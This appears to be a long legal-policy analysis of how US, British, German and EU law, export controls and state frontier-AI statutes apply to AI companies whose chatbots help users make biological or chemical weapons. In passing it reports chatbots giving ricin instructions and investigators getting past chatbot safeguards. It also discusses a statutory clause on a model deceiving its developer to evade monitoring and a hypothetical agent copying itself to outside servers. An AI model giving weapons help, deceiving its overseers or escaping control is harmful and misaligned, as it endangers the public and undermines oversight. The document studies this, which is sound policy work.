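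The federal law on sharing bomb-making information, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), covers instructions sent online. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that a person is guilty if they share instructions intending them to be used in a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends to use them that way. The abridged version notes that courts had already read "distribution" to include email in other contexts. In 2020 an American soldier, Jarrett Smith, pleaded guilty under section 842(p) after sending bomb-making instructions over the internet. A chatbot could give a user the same instructions, but a prosecutor relying on knowledge would have to find somebody at the company who knew what that user intended.

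Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Disclosing it is a crime if the person has reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, which is easier to prove than knowledge. It is far from clear how a court would apply the Act to a design produced by a private company's model.

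### The user, the company or nobody

A user who makes a toxin as a weapon is guilty under section 175, whether he learned the method from a chatbot or a library. If he only asks a model how to make it, he has probably committed no crime, since an attempt requires both the intention to commit the offence and a substantial step towards it. The model cannot be a defendant, because the law does not treat it as a person.

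The AI company can be a defendant, but employees don't read ordinary conversations, so an American court would have no employee's knowledge to attribute to the company. If the user does nothing with the answer, nobody has committed a crime, even though the model has given help that a weapons-assistance ban would forbid.

Monitoring can give the company that knowledge. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that ChatGPT gave users detailed instructions for producing ricin. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to American law enforcement. Once an employee has read such a conversation, the company knows what a particular user asked for, and continuing to help him would be legally very risky. Closing the account ends the help, and according to Herald Business, no American law requires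 AI companies to restrict or disclose such queries.

It is less clear whether a company has knowledge of a software-generated warning that no employee opens. A court would probably hold that it does not, unless the company had arranged to stay ignorant. The Supreme Court explained in 2011 that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. A company that turned off its monitoring because its lawyers feared what it would find might fit that description, while a company that had never built any monitoring might not.

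Every large AI company also knows in a general way that some of its users are dangerous. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that in November 2026 federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four popular chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. After that, companies can hardly claim not to know that their safeguards fail.

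But the Supreme Court has twice refused to treat such general awareness as aiding a crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) it rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to keep the group off their services. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided trafficking by supplying dealers they knew were selling to criminals. Both were civil cases, but the Court drew on criminal law's rules about accomplices.

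A prosecutor could argue that an AI company is more directly involved than these defendants were. Twitter carried messages that other people had written, and the gun makers sold through independent dealers, whereas an AI company's own product writes the instructions and gives them to the poisoner. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company knew of the plot.

### British and German offences

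Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 and Chemical Weapons Act 1996 mainly forbid making, holding and transferring the weapons. The general law on accomplices covers people who help, and the Serious Crime Act 2007 also covers someone who helps while believing that the other person will commit a crime, whether or not the crime takes place. As in America, this law is well suited to cases where an engineer knows the client's plans.

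Section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000 goes further, making it a crime to provide instruction in making or using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, including by making the instruction generally available. Prosecutors do not have to start by proving that the provider wanted to help terrorists. The accused has a defence if he acted wholly for some other purpose, and once he produces evidence of that, the prosecution has to disprove it. An AI company could easily produce such evidence, since its purpose is to sell subscriptions. Section 54 might therefore lead to an investigation of a company over its model's answers, but a conviction seems unlikely.

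Of the three countries' laws, Germany's is the most likely to cover a careless company. In the 1980s German firms helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and in 1990 a German court sentenced the head of one of them, Imhausen-Chemie, to five years in prison for export and tax offences. Later that year parliament tightened the War Weapons Control Act. Section 20 now sets a minimum sentence of two years in prison for anyone who develops, produces or trades in biological or chemical weapons, or who promotes (*fördert*) such an act. Providing plans or advice can count as promotion.

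Under section 20, a person who promotes such an act through gross carelessness (*Leichtfertigkeit*) can also be punished with up to three years in prison or a fine. An executive who ignored obvious warnings about a model could in principle be guilty without knowing of any particular weapon-maker. However, he would have to promote an actual weapons project, and a court might hold that a service open to everyone does not promote the crimes of the few who abuse it. German criminal courts convict only individuals, but authorities can fine a company for its managers' offences, normally up to €10 million for intentional ones, and confiscate the profit.

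| Offence | The user who makes the weapon | The company whose model helped him |
|---|---|---|
| US section 175 (biological) | Guilty | Guilty if it knowingly helped a state or organisation; for a lone user, only as a conspirator or accomplice |
| US section 229 (chemical) | Guilty | Guilty if it knowingly helped anyone |
| US section 842(p) (information) | Guilty only if he passes the information on with the required intent or knowledge | Guilty if it meant to help a violent crime or knew that the user planned one |
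| British Terrorism Act, section 54 | Guilty of other offences | Possibly covered, but with a defence if its purpose was wholly unrelated to terrorism |
| German War Weapons Control Act, section 20 | Guilty | Managers possibly guilty, even through gross carelessness; the company can only be fined |

A state with offences like these could fairly claim an X on the draft AI matrix for knowing help with biological and chemical weapons. Only Germany could cite much law against a merely careless company, and no German court seems to have applied the offence to an AI model.

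### Free speech and Section 230

American legislators could not simply delete the knowledge requirement from section 842(p), because the First Amendment protects most publication of true information. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and the court relied on that concession. A publisher that only suspected some readers were murderers would have had a much stronger defence. Section 842(p) is fairly safe constitutionally because it applies only to people who intend a violent crime or know of one.

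In 1979 the US government obtained an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after other people published similar material, so the higher courts never decided whether the injunction was lawful.

Courts have also not settled whether a model's answer counts as anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. If other judges agree, legislatures will have more freedom to regulate AI answers as they regulate the safety of products. If they disagree, a statute that requires testing and safeguards would still be easier to defend than one that punishes particular answers. Britain and Germany face a lower barrier to regulating AI answers because the European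 Convention on Human Rights expressly allows restrictions on speech to protect national security and prevent crime.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It expressly does not affect federal criminal law, so it would not block a prosecution under any of the three American weapons offences described here. It could matter in private lawsuits and prosecutions under state law. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* quotes a Florida congressman who wants Congress to repeal Section 230.

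Even there, a chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to Section 230's protection than a social network does. The law protects a service only for content from others, and the company that builds and runs a model is at least partly responsible for creating its answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection, and the law's two main authors have taken the same view. An AI company could still argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

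### The Florida investigation

No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI company over its model's answers, judging by news reports up to early December 2026. Florida has come closest, over an April 2025 shooting in which a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Chat records show that in the hours before the shooting, the accused man asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention. OpenAI says it identified his account after the attack and gave the information to the police.

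By 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was examining whether OpenAI had committed a crime, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting* (2026). Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who carries it out. Mondaq's *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers* identifies intent as the main difficulty. Prosecutors would need to show that OpenAI intended the wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored a clear risk. Uthmeier has therefore subpoenaed two years of internal policies and training materials on users' threats, which might reveal what employees knew.

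Uthmeier sued OpenAI on 1 June (Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In September he proposed a new state law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes heavy fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor. The proposal suggests that Uthmeier is not confident of winning under existing law, but it doesn't prove that existing law is inadequate, because prosecutors sometimes ask for a clearer offence while testing an old one.

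OpenAI has answered three private lawsuits over the shooting by arguing that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The court's decision will affect weapons cases too, because a recipe for a toxin is also factual information. Other prosecutors are relying on persuasion for now, and on 3 December a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against people planning gun violence (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026).

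### When an answer is an export

Export controls are more promising in one respect, because they already regulate knowledge as well as goods. American regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, and they list technology for producing many dangerous pathogens. Sending listed technology to most countries requires a licence. Sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States usually counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

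An AI's answer about weapons can fall outside these rules in several ways. If the user is an American in the United States, there is no export, even if he is dangerous. The regulations also exclude published information, meaning information that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. As with the exclusions in the frontier AI laws, lawyers would disagree about whether this exclusion covers an answer that combines published facts into an unpublished method.

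The company might also argue that it isn't the exporter. In advisory opinions since 2009, the US Commerce Department has treated a cloud provider as supplying computing power, and the customer as the exporter of whatever he creates with it. That reasoning fits a chatbot less well than a rented server where a customer stores his own designs, because the chatbot's user brings a question and the company's system supplies the technology.

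American catch-all controls on unlisted items depend on what the exporter knows. The regulations count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and officials may infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts. A related rule restricts what "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and American companies, do to support chemical and biological weapons work, even if no controlled item changes hands. It could cover an AI company that continued to serve a customer it knew was working for a foreign weapons laboratory. The exemption for published information would not help the company, because the rule restricts the service itself.

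The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applied these rules to AI in its *BIS Policy Statement* (2025), issued on 13 May. The statement covers companies that supply advanced chips, and Americans who provide support, for training AI models on behalf of parties headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. They may need a licence if they know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Companies may not "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning about the end use, to escape the requirement. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that the guidance is not a regulation, but it gives exporters knowledge that can trigger the licence requirement. The guidance is aimed at the training of foreign models, so it does not cover a California company whose finished chatbot answers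 a poisoner's question.

### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and restricted access to finished models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June not to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. It said it couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

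On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. By 30 June the department had lifted the restrictions on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic is the best evidence that a government can stop a dangerous model without passing an AI law. The models went offline the same day, but the letter's legal basis is doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that the letter relied on a power over emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence, and that treating access to a model as an export was new. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the models stay in the United States while customers abroad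 use them through the cloud, so it is unclear what has been exported. Anthropic complied, and the restrictions ended before any court had to decide the question.

The letter would show treaty partners that the American government had acted once, but not that anyone had a duty to act. The same department could ignore the next model or lift a restriction after a phone call from the company. The restriction also legally applied only to foreigners, and it protected Americans from other Americans only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones quickly enough.

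### The European rules on technical assistance

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 covers goods and know-how with both civil and military uses. It controls exports of listed technology and, separately, "technical assistance", which includes advice, training and passing on working skills by electronic means. A chatbot's help in fixing a foreign laboratory's failing process fits this definition quite well.

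A provider's duties are limited. It needs authorisation if the authorities tell it that the listed items it is helping with may be meant for weapons of mass destruction. If it learns this on its own, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. Member states may extend the rule to unlisted items. The rule does not cover information in the public domain or help to a resident of the provider's own country. A chatbot company would rarely receive a warning from the authorities about one of its millions of users, and without one it has a duty only if it knows what the user is doing.

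### One poisoning, three companies

Suppose an American in Ohio, with no links to any group, makes ricin over three weeks with a chatbot's help and kills two colleagues with it. He is guilty of murder and weapons offences in every version of this case, and the versions differ only in how much the company knew.

In the worst version, the company's tests showed that its filters failed in long conversations, and managers released the model anyway. Section 842(p) would probably not apply, because nobody at the company knew of this man or meant to help him. Prosecutors would have a better chance with section 229, since ricin is a toxic chemical as well as a biological toxin, but they would have to persuade a court that knowing about faulty filters amounts to knowingly assisting a poisoner. They could also consider state manslaughter charges for recklessness.

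On the same facts, German prosecutors could charge the managers with promoting the production of a weapon. In Britain, a company can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if its senior managers' gross failures caused a death, though the company would argue that the poisoner caused the death. The American case would be much simpler if an employee had read the man's messages and left his account open.

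Suppose instead that the company never tested long conversations, though any competent developer would have. The American weapons offences do not cover this failure, and export controls are irrelevant because the user is an American at home. Germany could still prosecute if the company was grossly careless. Otherwise the families could sue for negligence, and a state might sue over misleading safety claims. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports a suit of this kind. These lawsuits might cost the company more than a fine would, but they come after the deaths. A ban on AI help with weapons most needs new legislation in this case, because a duty to test before release would have applied before the man opened his account.

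In the last version, the company tested thoroughly, fixed what it found and watched for misuse, but the man used a trick that nobody had seen before. No weapons offence in the three countries would apply to the company, and few people would want one to. The company might be in more trouble if the man had been a foreigner living abroad, because the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving that the exporter knew anything was wrong. If the answer counted as listed technology and the company as its exporter, even a blameless company could have to pay a penalty.

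## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Unlike the weapons offences, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois put duties on AI companies before anyone gets hurt. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois law's main duties do not apply until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three. If the United States joined a ban on AI help with weapons, these would be the most relevant AI statutes it could cite.

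### What California requires

Most of the duties in SB 53 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) apply only to "large" frontier developers. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds to that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

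Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller company's report need only give basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and contact details. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outsiders took part in them. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

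A model can also be dangerous before release, when only the developer's staff use it. Large developers must therefore send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

Companies must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

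Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of the act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would break the act without risking this penalty.

### A duty to keep one's own rules

SB 53 requires a company to have and follow a policy on the danger that its models will help people build weapons, but the company decides what the policy is. The law does not prohibit the company from releasing a model that gives such help.

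Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and tests show that each can coach a beginner through making a nerve agent. Company A has promised in its framework to withhold such a model until outside experts confirm that the safeguards work. Company B's framework allows release with a content filter. If both companies release their models with the same filter and without outside confirmation, Company A has broken the law and Company B has not, although both models put the public in equal danger.

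The rule makes strict promises legally risky, so Company A's lawyers will probably suggest softening the framework. The company must publish a change within 30 days after making it, so it could rewrite the framework, release the model the next morning and explain the rewrite weeks later, though its transparency report might reveal the change sooner.

Publicity, however, gives companies a reason to avoid lax frameworks. Journalists, customers and rival firms can compare the frameworks, and an obviously lax one may damage a company's reputation. Large developers also can no longer abandon a commitment quietly.

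The act's prohibition of materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk does more to support a weapons ban. If a company's tests show that its model can help someone poison people and it tells the public that the risk is low, the attorney general can sue before anyone is harmed. The prohibition exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that honestly published the alarming results and released the model anyway would not break this rule.

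The act requires testing only indirectly. The framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, and the company must do what the framework describes. But the act sets no minimum test and does not require anyone to measure uplift, so a framework that promised only a few hours of chemistry questions might well comply.

In the case of the Ohio man who poisoned two colleagues, SB 53 would work better than the weapons offences if managers knew that their filters failed in long conversations. California would not have to prove that anyone knew of the poisoner, only that the company had broken its framework or misled the public. A company that never tested long conversations would be liable only if it had promised to test them.

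California's legislators wrote in their findings that they want "to create more transparency" and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, they chose disclosure over control or capability restrictions because they believed disclosure would produce the information that future policy needs.

### New York's registration system

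The RAISE Act, as amended by New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of California's duties, often word for word. It differs mainly in creating a dedicated regulator, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The act charges large developers proportional shares of the office's running costs, which partly addresses the worry that a legislature will pass a law and then not fund it.

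From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. It includes nothing about safety, and the act gives the office no safety grounds for rejecting it, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so treaty partners could at least see which companies the American rules cover.

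New York requires an incident report within 72 hours of when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If a company learned the essential facts on 3 March, its report would be due by 6 March in New York and by 18 March in California. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and apply only to large developers.

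The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees would have to rely on New York's general labour law. It also defines a "person" who can be a developer as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. This excludes a government laboratory that trained a frontier model. Illinois uses the same definition, so a partner government would learn nothing from either statute about US government laboratories' own systems.

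The new office can make rules, and it may consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. New York could therefore ask for more information, perhaps including test results on weapons, without a new law.

### Illinois and the outside auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires a check by somebody outside the company. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

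The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant technical experience and gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive files on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

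The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's rules, such as those on frameworks and transparency reports, but does not have to test the model. Company B, with its weak framework and its content filter, would pass the audit as long as it had followed its own policy and reported it honestly. The audit would catch a company that promised tests and skipped them, which is useful because outsiders could not easily discover this from a published summary.

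State officials can ask for access to the audit report, but their access is also limited because the company may still redact trade secrets and security details. The act exempts any unredacted copies held by officials from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. A treaty partner would see only the redacted version on the company's website.

The Illinois act carries the same penalties as New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York.

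### California's auditor laws

Two California laws of 9 September 2026 regulate auditors without requiring audits. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

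SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The main incentive is that an audit done to the state's standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, so a company that expects to be sued might pay for one.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the companion law, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling or conducting the audits the law covers must register first. Registered auditors must meet independence standards and may not retaliate against whistleblowers, and the agency can remove them from the registry or refer them to the attorney general.

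Illinois's first compulsory audits could begin in January 2028. California's criteria for good auditors are due that month, and California's registration rule starts a year later, so an Illinois developer may have to choose its first auditors before any state has tested a method for judging them. California's registry could be valuable by 2030 if other states copy Illinois's audit requirement.

### How the laws score

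| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI help with weapons itself prohibited? | No | No | No | No |
| Is testing required? | Only as the company's framework provides | Only as the company's framework provides | Only as the company's framework provides | No |
| Who checks? | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; attorney general can sue | Office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports; attorney general can sue | Private auditor every year from 2028; emergency agency and attorney general review incident reports | State vets and registers auditors |
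| What must companies tell the public? | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports and redacted audit | Nothing new |
| What must they tell the state? | Incidents within 15 days; internal-use summaries | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries; ownership and contacts | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries; redacted audit | Auditors, not developers, describe their methods |
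| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Auditor loses its designation or registration |

On the draft AI matrix, the three developer laws would get an X for the text of their incident reporting rules and a question mark for testing. An examiner filling in the matrix accurately would leave all three blank in the row for help with weapons and look to the federal weapons offences instead.

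### California's definition of a critical safety incident

The row on incident reports needs a closer look, because a company has to report only what the law counts as an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
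3. a company loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the company's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first and third kinds require a victim, and the second requires harm. Only the deception clause can apply before any harm has occurred. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, presumably so that companies do not hesitate to run such tests.

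Applied to five invented events, the definition gives some odd results.

| Event | Must the company report it in California? |
|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No |
| A chatbot coaches a user in growing a dangerous pathogen, and police arrest him before he can release it | No |
| An AI agent copies itself to outside servers, and engineers shut it down within an hour | Only if it deceived the company in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
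| A user makes ricin with a chatbot's help and kills two people | Probably not |
| A thief retrains a stolen model, and his customer uses it to kill one person | Yes |

The second clause makes the ricin case uncertain. Two deaths are far below the act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so most lawyers would say that no such risk had materialised. A prosecutor could answer that a model able to help with ricin posed a foreseeable risk of mass poisoning, and that the two deaths resulted from that risk. No court appears to have decided the question.

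The arrest in the second case matters most for a ban on AI help with weapons. The model has given help that the treaty would forbid, the safeguards have failed, and the company may have the whole conversation in its logs, yet the company does not have to file an incident report with California.

The 24-hour rule also does not cover near misses, although it appears designed for them. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already meet one of the four definitions of such an incident. If someone steals model weights on Monday and threatens an attack on Friday, SB 53 does not require the developer to warn the authorities until somebody is injured, unless another clause applies.

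One argument for a narrow definition is that users constantly try to trick chatbots, and an office that received a report of every attempt would soon stop reading them. Another is that injury is easier to establish than danger, so companies and officials would argue less about whether a report was due. But aviation authorities collect reports of serious near misses as well as crashes by asking whether an accident was highly probable, and a legislature could use a similar test for AI.

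SB 53 also lets employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The whistleblower chapter has its own, broader definition of an incident, which adds property damage and covers smaller general-purpose models. That definition protects more employees but does not expand what the company must report. The chapter gives employees no right to approach an international body.

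New York and Illinois copied California's four-part definition, so their shorter deadlines do not help with near misses. Their regulators will also receive reports in confidence and publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries. California's first summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. California's office may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's may send them to "other governmental entities", which the act does not define and which might include a foreign regulator.

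If the first California summary records no incidents, it will give a treaty partner only weak evidence that companies are keeping their models from helping with weapons. Nothing serious may have happened, or stolen models and foiled weapons plots may have fallen outside the law's definition of an incident.

### Supporters and critics

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the act as "commonsense guardrails" that build public trust without holding back innovation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters see it as a first step and that Newsom offers it as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have largely followed this model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish and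 carry out safety frameworks.

The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Daniel Didech, a state representative who backed it, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, where governments built safeguards instead of banning the technology or leaving it alone.

Industry support can mean that a law is sensible or that it requires little, and here it probably means some of both. California's legislators noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently. The acts therefore change least for the most careful companies and matter more for careless competitors and for careful companies that come under pressure to drop their commitments.

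Companies' lawyers worry more about the number of laws. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state rules. This complaint is not very strong for the California, New York and Illinois laws, because they share most of their definitions and a company can meet all their deadlines by following the shortest. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to do something similar and comply with the strictest common standard.

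The computing threshold draws a more serious objection. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047, California's earlier bill, warned that a fixed threshold misses capable small models and might eventually cover routine AI development. SB 53 keeps a fixed threshold, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies and models the definitions cover, which a treaty partner would also want to know. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations.

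The laws are too weak for people who want a ban, and the legislative record suggests that they had to be weak to become law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 over concerns that it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade association.

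New York came closer to a ban on AI help with weapons. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Critical harm meant 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A weapons-assistance ban needs this kind of rule about release, though this one left the judgment to the developer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment that made those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with a version that contains no prohibition on release.

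## AI laws in the European Union, China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

The voluntary code attached to the EU's AI Act includes a rule against releasing dangerous models. New York's legislature passed a similar rule and then removed it. China reviews chatbots before the public can use them, South Korea has a safety duty backed by small fines, and the United Kingdom has no statute on advanced AI models. Under a ban on AI help with weapons, all four could send their treaty partners some evidence of compliance, but the documents would have little in common.

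### What the EU requires of model providers

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies directly in all 27 EU countries, so none of them needs its own statute to bind AI companies. Its strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the European counterpart of frontier models. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add smaller models to the group, which could bring in some of the small but capable models that American laws miss.

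A model that only designs proteins would probably still fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models, expects them to be able to produce language or turn text into images or video.

Article 55, which activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces, gives the providers of systemic-risk models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
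- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

None of these duties mentions weapons, but the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists, among systemic risks, the ways a model can make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to find and exploit flaws in software. Recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret a regulation, but they create no duties by themselves.

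The Act bans some uses of AI outright. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools among the main bans, but nothing about weapons. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The Act therefore bans "nudification" apps but treats a chatbot that could help someone make a nerve agent as a risk for its provider to manage.

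The EU may have banned nudification apps but not AI help with weapons, even though weapons seem the greater harm, because the apps have hardly any lawful use, whereas a model that knows enough chemistry to be dangerous is also useful to thousands of chemists. Still, the new ban shows that the EU can prohibit a kind of AI output when it wants to.

The Act also excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not generally cover research on a model before its release. An EU country that submitted the Act to its treaty partners would therefore have to cite another law in the draft matrix's row on state systems or leave that row blank.

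### Weapons in the Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote to help companies show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and in 2025 Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

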